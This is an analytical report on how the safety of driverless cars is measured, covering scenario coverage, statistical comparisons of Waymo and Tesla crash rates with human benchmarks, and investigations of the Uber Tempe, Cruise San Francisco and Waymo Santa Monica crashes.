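Waymo has published a rare measure of how much a scenario list can leave out. Before it began driverless operation, its staff reviewed 419 simulated collisions from road tests in which a safety driver had taken over. In each, the software was responding to another road user. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, the existing scenario database did not cover 106 of them, or 25%. Waymo added scenarios to fill the gap. The review could find only situations that had come up during road testing, so the number of scenarios still missing is unknown.

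Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, propose measuring how well a set of scenarios matches real driving. They use five conditions with two values each, such as clear or bad weather and highway or urban road, which makes 32 combinations. The mismatch is

distance = ½ × sum over all combinations of |share in the scenario set − share in real driving|

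It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The method gives a range instead of a single number because nobody knows the real shares exactly.

In an invented example of 1,600 scenarios, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a distance of between 0.001 and 0.005 from the real-world mix of conditions, which they interpret as highly representative. That distance seems too small, because they had deliberately included extra bad weather, night driving and other difficult conditions. The proportions they give imply a distance of about 0.11 from the real-world mix they started with. They probably estimated the real shares mainly from the scenario set's own counts. They do warn that the scenarios and the real-world reference often come from the same limited data, which can hide biases the two share.

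Even with independent data, the method can detect a shortage only in categories someone has defined. For example, a set could have the right share of rainy nights but include no one carrying a mattress.

### Who chooses and scores the tests

Developers usually select the scenarios, run the simulator and decide what counts as a pass, as Waymo did in the Chandler study. Claims Journal (2021) quoted Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research and an author of the paper, as saying the study "helps validate" the company's belief that its software can improve road safety by replacing human drivers. Hiring an outside firm that didn't know the purpose of the reconstructions was a good precaution, but outsiders can't repeat the simulations without Waymo's software. A regulator could reduce the developer's control over the results by keeping some scenarios secret until the software is finished,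 then observing the tests.

The United Nations body that writes international vehicle rules has a broader assessment method, which combines simulation with an audit of the developer's safety management, track tests, road tests and monitoring after launch. An auditor can ask why the developer left out a scenario, and the track and road tests give assessors results that don't depend on the developer's simulator. A short road test will seldom include a dangerous emergency, though. Monitoring can pick up situations nobody imagined, but by then the public is already sharing the road with the cars.

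## What the crash records of driverless fleets show

Waymo's driverless cars have covered enough miles for researchers to compare their crashes statistically with those of human drivers. The evidence is fairly strong for injuries but much weaker for deaths, because deaths are far rarer.

### Miles without a death

A fleet with no deaths so far may simply have been lucky. Suppose its true rate is r deaths per mile. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−r × n). To rule out the rate r with 95% confidence, the fleet has to drive far enough for that chance to fall to 5%:

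e^(−r × n) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r, or about 3 ÷ r

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND made this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the American rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. Waymo had driven 271 million by the end of June 2026. If there had been no deaths over that distance, it would be almost enough to show that Waymo's cars were no deadlier than the American average. Showing that they were at most half as deadly would take twice the distance.

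One death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two raise it to about 580 million. The formula also assumes that deaths are independent, which they wouldn't be if the whole fleet shared a flaw.

### When the software or the city changes

The formula assumes that every mile tests the same system in the same conditions, but Waymo's total combines miles from every software release that has driven without a human driver. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes for a useful comparison. At just under 4 million miles a week, one release would have to stay in service for about 16 months to cover 275 million miles.

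Crash risk also differs between cities. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have almost four times as many crashes with serious injuries per mile as those in Phoenix, so a good record in Phoenix is weak evidence that a driverless fleet would be safe in San Francisco.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise between throwing out the old evidence after every change, which would be wasteful, and counting it in full, which would be overconfident. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a complete probability distribution for the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. A complete distribution is hard to justify, so in the conservative version the analyst specifies only a few beliefs and reports the lowest confidence given by any distribution consistent with them.

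*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this to a car that drives in the same city in winter and then in summer. An assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios in each season. The assessor is also 90% confident that the car does no worse in summer than in winter, because difficult conditions make up 9% of scenarios in summer and 14% in winter.

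The claim being tested is that the car fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the method gives a confidence of at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence because it can't remove the assessor's doubt about whether the car does worse in summer.

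The example keeps the software fixed, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave cases where both the software and the conditions change to future work. The same reasoning could apply to a software update if an assessor could give a probability that the new release is no worse than the old one, but that probability is hard to justify for a retrained neural network.

### How to build a human benchmark

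Researchers compare a driverless fleet's crash rate with that of human drivers, known as the human benchmark. Waymo calculates its benchmark from police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, leaving out freeways.

Waymo then corrects for crashes that nobody reports to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

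Another adjustment accounts for where in the city the cars drive:

benchmark = sum over all areas of (share of Waymo's miles in the area × human crash rate in the area)

Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 downtown. If they do 80% of their driving in the suburbs, their citywide rate is 2.8. If Waymo does 75% of its driving downtown, the human benchmark adjusted to match is 5.0. The adjustment is reasonable, because downtown streets are harder for any driver, but in this example it nearly doubles the benchmark and so increases the number of crashes Waymo can claim to avoid.

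Researchers comparing driverless fleets with human drivers also have to use the rate of crashed vehicles rather than the rate of crashes. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look about three-quarters worse than them.

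Official mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for its cars' heavier use at night, when crash rates are higher. This probably makes its cars look worse in the comparison than they are. None of the five comparison areas gets much snow, so the results don't show how the cars perform in it.

### Four sets of results

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo staff wrote the paper, and it passed peer review. Waymo summarises the findings as 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the human benchmarks, 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists, and 96% fewer at intersections.

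The study also found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. By Waymo's latest benchmark, human drivers would have had about 12 such crashes over that distance, so an 85% reduction means Waymo's cars had roughly two. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be between about 40% and 98%.

Researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability insurance claims instead of police reports. A liability claim is a demand that the driver's side pay for someone else's loss, so claims partly reflect who was responsible. Their first study, over 3.8 million miles, found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. The second covered 25.3 million miles in four cities. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), it found 88% fewer property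 claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, and both differences were statistically significant.

The most independent comparison is *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that covers about 50 million Waymo miles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't crashes on public roads, then kept only the crashes that "a reasonable person" would have reported to the police. They judged each crash by the nature of the impact instead of the repair bill, because damage to costly sensors can make a minor crash look severe. This left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars.

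Waymo's newest release extends the company's own comparison with human drivers to 271.3 million miles. In an earlier edition, with data to the end of 2025, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The table shows crash rates relative to human drivers, where 1 means the same rate and 0.2 means 80% fewer crashes, with 95% intervals in brackets. The intervals for Waymo's release are calculated from its crash counts and treat the human rate as exact.

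| Type of crash | Waymo, to June 2026 | Teoh and colleagues, 2021 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All that a person would report to the police | Not in the main comparison | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Any injury | 0.18 (0.15 to 0.21) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.15) | Not calculated |
| With a pedestrian | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.16) | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| With a cyclist | 0.14 (0.06 to 0.26) | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
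| With a motorcyclist | 0.18 (0.08 to 0.37) | 0.40 (0.06 to 2.81) |

The two columns show similar figures for injury crashes, even though the researchers built their benchmarks differently. The figures for cyclists differ, but the IIHS figure is based on only three crashes and is compatible with a large reduction or a large increase. In the last three rows, Waymo counts only crashes with injuries, while Teoh and colleagues count any reportable crash.

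### Minor crashes and San Francisco

The largest dispute about under-reporting is over minor crashes. A federal order has required driverless operators to report crashes since 2021, and until June 2025 it covered almost any contact. According to Waymo, 41% of the collisions in its reports changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Teoh and colleagues found 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars on public roads before they removed the minor ones. If they had compared all 372 with police-reported human crashes, Waymo's crash rate would have been 83% above the human rate instead of 68% below it.

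Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by removing minor crashes from Waymo's data. Their judgements are subjective, but two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. The crashes they classed as reportable were also much more likely to have involved the police. Waymo instead raised the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

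Waymo's result also depends heavily on San Francisco. The company's own injury rate is similar everywhere, but its benchmark varies greatly.

| Area | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

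Waymo estimates that its cars avoided 841 injury crashes, about 500 of them in the San Francisco area. Teoh and colleagues put the human injury rate there at 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. The correction for under-reporting explains part of the difference. Geography probably explains most of the rest, because the IIHS rate covers a large urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most.

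If we replace Waymo's San Francisco benchmark with the IIHS rate, corrected for under-reporting, the reduction in injury crashes across all five areas falls from 82% to 71%. If we also drop the under-reporting correction everywhere, it falls to 57%. That is still a large reduction, and the comparison is unfair to Waymo because it counts all of the company's injury crashes but only the human ones that reached the police.

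San Francisco was also where Waymo had its weakest result among the larger markets in the IIHS comparison. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. The San Francisco estimate is based on 25 crashes, and its interval runs from 4% to 58% lower. The human rate was drawn from a wide area, which probably made Waymo look worse than it should have.

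### Which drivers, and in which cars?

Waymo compares its cars with the average driver instead of a careful one, partly because no one knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. By Waymo's benchmark, these drivers would need to crash less than a fifth as often as the average driver to match Waymo's injury rate.

Data on human ride-hailing drivers, who might seem a better comparison, are scarce and inconsistent. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover found that automated cars with safety drivers in San Francisco crashed about as often as Uber's human drivers. But the rate for Uber's drivers was below both of the human ride-hailing rates that two university institutes had estimated for Cruise, so the benchmark varied by source even for one occupation in one city.

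Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics think the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. That would be what Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. To test this, the Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reduction in injury claims shrank only from 92% to 90%, and in property claims from 88% to 86%. These figures imply that drivers of the newer cars had about 20% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, so better equipment and any other differences among people who drive newer cars explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

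### Empty cars and missing freeways

Driverless cars often travel empty, so a crash can injure fewer people. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty Waymo. An injury or possible injury occurred in 19% of these 31 crashes, compared with 45% of the crashes in which the Waymo had people inside. If the 45% rate had applied to all 64 crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74% instead of 81%.

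The preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that empty cars had a larger effect on how severe crashes appear. Above a threshold of severity, 28% of driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of crashes involving human-driven vehicles. When the driverless car was occupied, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. This estimate is approximate because occupied trips may differ from empty ones in route, speed or time of day.

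Empty cars are also a real benefit, provided the extra traffic doesn't cause more crashes. Waymo points out that its airbags can deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the reduction in injuries.

The lack of freeway comparisons is harder to resolve. Waymo and IIHS both compared driving on surface streets only, and Waymo considers its freeway mileage too small for a separate comparison. The crash statistics therefore provide no evidence that the freeway service California has now banned is safe.

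Waymo also counts only crashes in which something touched its car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash in October 2025 that this rule leaves out. A routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. Just over two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around the Waymo hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

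Waymo doesn't count crashes in which its own car touched nothing, because police data don't count such vehicles either. But a driverless car may be more likely than a human driver to stop in a strange place, and Waymo's count leaves out any crashes this causes among other vehicles.

### Who hits whom

Waymo's comparisons include every crash involving its cars, regardless of blame. To assess responsibility, the newsletter Understanding AI read the company's reports on 78 crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 that caused an injury or an airbag deployment.

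| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Another road user hit a moving Waymo, or crossed its path | 12 |
| Nothing touched the Waymo | 2 |
| Responsibility was mixed or unclear | 4 |

Only one of the 78 crashes involved a moving Waymo hitting a person or vehicle in a way that might have been its fault. The car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. The review found that Waymo's other possible mistakes mostly involved excessive caution, such as stopping in the wrong place. In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving car, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Two other cars may have braked or stopped for no good reason before someone hit them from behind.

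Sudden braking by Waymo's cars doesn't seem to make other vehicles hit them from behind more often than they hit human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile, though the interval for the ratio of the two rates, 0.35 to 1.03, just includes 1, or no difference. Waymo's much larger sample has 88 injury crashes between the front of one vehicle and the rear of another, against 169 expected for human drivers. Some of the 88 may still have been avoidable.

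Jang compared how often driverless cars strike other vehicles and are struck by them in rear-end crashes, a method that needs no mileage data. Each such crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so among human drivers the two roles are equally common. Driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck by one (interval 5 to 23). The result was similar without Waymo, but there were so few crashes that the interval ran from 0 to 45.

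In Jang's comparison, single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. Waymo's own data show a similar pattern. Its cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 expected, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72 expected.

The companies still supply most of the evidence on blame. When Jang used a language model to read the reports, its output often followed the operator's wording instead of the physical facts. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as such in only 7 of them. Jang therefore used the contact data for the rear-end comparison. IIHS's researchers and Understanding AI's reviewer may have read more accurately than the model, but they relied on similar descriptions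 written by the companies.

The crash rates also depend on company data, because Waymo supplies its own mileage figures. Waymo publishes its crash lists and mileage so that others can repeat the calculations, and they can partly check the serious crashes against police reports. Outsiders can find arithmetic errors by repeating the calculations, but they can't easily tell whether the mileage is right.

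### More crashes in Los Angeles

Crash totals can give a very different impression from crash rates. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (October 2026) reported 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 so far in 2026. Of the 2026 crashes, just over 80% caused no apparent injury, 15% possible injuries and fewer than 1% a suspected serious injury. The Waymo was standing still in 82 of the 186.

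Waymo's mileage in Los Angeles grew faster than its number of crashes. From the start of 2025 to June 2026, Waymo drove about 62 million miles there, 12 times as many as in 2024. It had about six times as many crashes over a slightly longer period.

The newspaper also reported that Waymo's crash rate had fallen from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. The drop overstates the improvement in safety because NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting property damage in June 2025, so a crash that counted in 2023 might not count now.

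Serious injuries are less sensitive to such changes. Waymo reports none in 67 million driverless miles in Los Angeles through June 2026, compared with about 11 expected from human drivers. Under the earlier formula, the upper limit on Waymo's true rate is 3 ÷ 67 million, or 0.045 per million miles. That is about 70% below the human benchmark of 0.15, so luck is a poor explanation. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, who compiled the crash data, thinks autonomous vehicles are probably much safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only in the places where they now operate.

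### Three fatal crashes

The Los Angeles Times listed three fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos by October 2026, and Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them. The first fatal crash involving an autonomous vehicle with no safety driver happened in San Francisco in January 2025, when a collision involving an empty Waymo and at least five vehicles killed one person.

In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Arizona hit a Waymo from behind and fell into the road, where an oncoming car struck him and drove off, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). The third crash killed a pedestrian in Dallas in August 2026, and a Waymo was one of the vehicles involved. The list excludes the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, because that car had a safety driver.

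The IIHS data offer a way to judge whether this number is low. In the areas it studied, human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, partly because a crash between two cars counts twice. At the IIHS rate, human-driven vehicles would be in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles.

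Waymo had two fatal crashes over that distance, in San Francisco and Arizona. This count excludes the Dallas crash, which happened later and in a city the mileage total doesn't cover. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from 96% below the human rate to 21% above it, so Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to show whether its rate is lower.

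The human rate may also be too high for a fair comparison. About a fifth of the human crashes in the IIHS data, but none of Waymo's, happened on roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour, where crashes are deadlier. On slower streets, human drivers might have had fewer than six.

If we count only deaths for which Waymo appeared to be at fault, the total is zero. The upper limit is 3 ÷ 271 million, or about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. The equivalent human rate is probably a little below the national 1.10, since people outside cars are responsible for some deaths. So even zero at-fault deaths over this distance is not quite enough to show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

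The 95% reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries doesn't show whether Waymo's cars reduce deaths. The figure compares three crashes with 58 expected, and two of the three were probably the fatal ones in San Francisco and Arizona. Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low.

How soon the numbers become conclusive depends on how safe the cars are. If they continue to have a third as many fatal crashes as expected, another year of driving at the current pace would probably bring the whole interval below the human rate. If their true rate were only 20% lower than the human rate, showing it would take more than 4 billion miles, or over 20 years. A serious flaw in a new release could change the rate in the meantime.

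### What Tesla's figures omit

Tesla's published safety statistics have mostly covered its supervised system, and they give miles driven per crash. A good result reflects the software and the supervising driver together, so it can't show how the software would perform alone.

Miles per crash can also be misleading. An increase from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the number of crashes over the same distance, while an equal increase from 750,000 to a million cuts it by only a quarter. Waymo recommends crashes per mile for this reason.

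The public lacks the mileage and crash details needed to calculate a meaningful crash rate for Tesla's driverless taxis. Tesla hasn't made clear how many of its ten million "autonomous" miles had no supervisor, and it redacts almost all the important information from its federal crash reports, according to Understanding AI. Without the crash descriptions, researchers can't separate minor contact from crashes that a person would report, the way IIHS did for Waymo.

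Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August until Understanding AI's review in the spring of 2026. This is weak evidence of safety because its fleet had driven very little without supervision. By late July 2026, Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles. Under Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin, people driving that distance would have about 1.2 injury crashes on average and about a 29% chance of having none.

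## What investigations of single crashes found

Crash rates don't show why a car hit someone, so investigators reconstruct individual crashes from logs, video and interviews. They have published the most detail on crashes involving an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco in 2023. They have not finished investigating a crash in Santa Monica in January 2026, in which a Waymo struck a child.

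### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo with a safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents but doesn't assign legal blame, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

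| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
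| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | The car sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | | The safety driver turns the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, when she was about 107 metres away. But whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, and without them it couldn't calculate that she was moving sideways. It instead assumed she would move as objects of that type usually do, and a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually travels along it. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did. Uber's safety drivers regularly encountered people crossing away from crosswalks.

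The second software problem was a setting Uber chose deliberately to avoid braking hard for false alarms. It limited the car's deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly the deceleration could increase. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software waited one second for the hazard to clear or the safety driver to act. It then braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision, and not to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

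Within those limits, a car at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before reaching her. Braking at 1.2 seconds could only have reduced the impact speed. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking as hard as the limits allowed would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph, because the brakes would still have been building up force. Under the looser limit on build-up that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

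Volvo's own emergency braking could have been a backup, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car could not resolve conflicting brake commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also found in closed-course tests that the standard car either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed a lot.

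### The safety driver and her employer

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. In a test at the same hour four days later, a police officer driving the car slowly could make out a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres, though the officer knew to look for someone. A car travelling at 45 mph takes almost 10 seconds to cover that distance.

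Uber had made this kind of lapse more likely. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one so it could run more cars. It had a camera pointed at the driver but rarely checked the footage, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's footage before the crash. The company knew about the risk, because it had caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone rule in less than a year. It had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager.

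The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's light supervision of testing. Ranking the driver's distraction first is debatable. She broke a clear rule, but people tend to stop paying attention when they monitor a machine that is nearly always right, and Uber had designed its emergency response to depend on an attentive driver.

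Within nine months of the crash, Uber had put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and made the software retain an object's earlier positions. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than 4 seconds before the original impact. Uber could probably have made most of these changes before Herzberg died.

Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber. They charged the safety driver with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

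### San Francisco, October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman crossed a San Francisco street against the signal. She passed in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

Cruise commissioned two reports on the crash, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's response and one from the engineering firm Exponent on the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines them into a single timeline. The robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would leave the lane before it arrived. That prediction was correct, but Koopman considers the manoeuvre inconsistent with California's rule on slowing for pedestrians in crosswalks.

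About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, its software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but it didn't account for that possibility. The Nissan struck her about two seconds later, in view of the robotaxi's camera, and the robotaxi kept its speed. Its software then tracked her only for brief intervals.

The pedestrian entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of the car. Exponent concluded that immediate braking would have avoided hitting her. The car sent its brake command half a second after she entered the lane and hit her at 18.6 mph. Few human drivers could have reacted within 0.78 seconds, but Exponent accepted that some would have braked or swerved in this type of situation. A driver who saw the Nissan hit her would have had almost 3 seconds to react.

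### How pulling over caused more harm

The robotaxi stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath it. One twentieth of a second later it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph.

The software had classified the collision as a side impact. It had tracked the woman poorly just before the crash, and the car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of her. The software began to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition, which can be sensible after a glancing blow from the side. But the woman was under the car, so any movement was dangerous. A map error also contributed to the decision to move.

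The woman's lower legs remained visible to a side camera. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. Her body made a wheel slip, and the software responded by stopping the car, which came to rest 8.8 seconds after the first impact. Otherwise the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Remote staff connected within 5 seconds, but the car was already moving by then. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that the car could have waited for confirmation from remote staff before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. Koopman thinks criticism of robotaxis that had stopped and blocked traffic may have influenced the design. Blocking traffic causes real problems, but the software had braked for an object on the assumption that it might be a person, and it only needed to apply the same assumption after stopping.

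### What regulators weren't shown

Cruise (2024) published Quinn Emanuel's report in a regulatory filing. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging, including some who were about to brief officials. Those briefing officials planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but not to mention it themselves. The law firm found that connection problems probably kept regulators from seeing the video clearly in three meetings. City police, fire and transport officials did see the full video and discuss the dragging.

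Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The video Cruise showed journalists ended at about the moment the robotaxi reached the woman. Managers were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that blamed the robotaxi and didn't mention the Nissan. Cruise was right to object to those stories, but its correction was also misleading because it left out the dragging.

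The law firm found no proof that Cruise staff had intended to mislead regulators. The firm, which was working for Cruise and General Motors, interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, noted that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. The finding became harder to defend in November 2024, when Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

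California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company recalled 950 cars the next month. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise later agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. Koopman attributes the earlier shutdown of operations mainly to Cruise's poor disclosure. The final closure is harder to attribute to one crash, because the business was also losing a lot of money.

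### Santa Monica, January 2026

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica and turned, now empty, into the next street. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes five vehicles queueing in the opposite lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

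The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) quotes Waymo saying that its car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 before contact, and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This is plausible evidence that the car braked faster than a human would have. But peer review of the model doesn't verify how Waymo applied it to this crash, and this type of model starts the human driver at the speed the software had already chosen.

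NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened a federal investigation into that earlier choice, to determine whether the car had exercised "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children nearby. The investigation covers how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, whether they obey speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact.

Waymo's own figures suggest how much the approach speed mattered. Braking with the same force over the same distance always takes the same amount off the square of the speed:

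17² − 6² = 253

A car that started at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl, because its squared speed was only 15² = 225. The modelled human's braking reduces squared speed by 17² − 14² = 93. If that human had approached at 10 mph, the impact speed would have been at most √(100 − 93), or under 3 mph. A person who reacted more slowly than Waymo's software but drove past the queue at 10 mph would therefore have hit her at a lower speed than the software did. These figures are approximate, and they don't show that careful drivers do pass a school queue at 10 mph.

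The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph one. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably breaking the 15 mph limit moments earlier. At a steady 17 mph, it would have left the 15 mph zone about 1.6 seconds before reaching the point of impact. But it had recently turned a corner and may have been accelerating, so its speed at the boundary could have been lower. The NTSB hasn't published that speed or determined a probable cause, and its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the case as ongoing.

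### Comparing the causes

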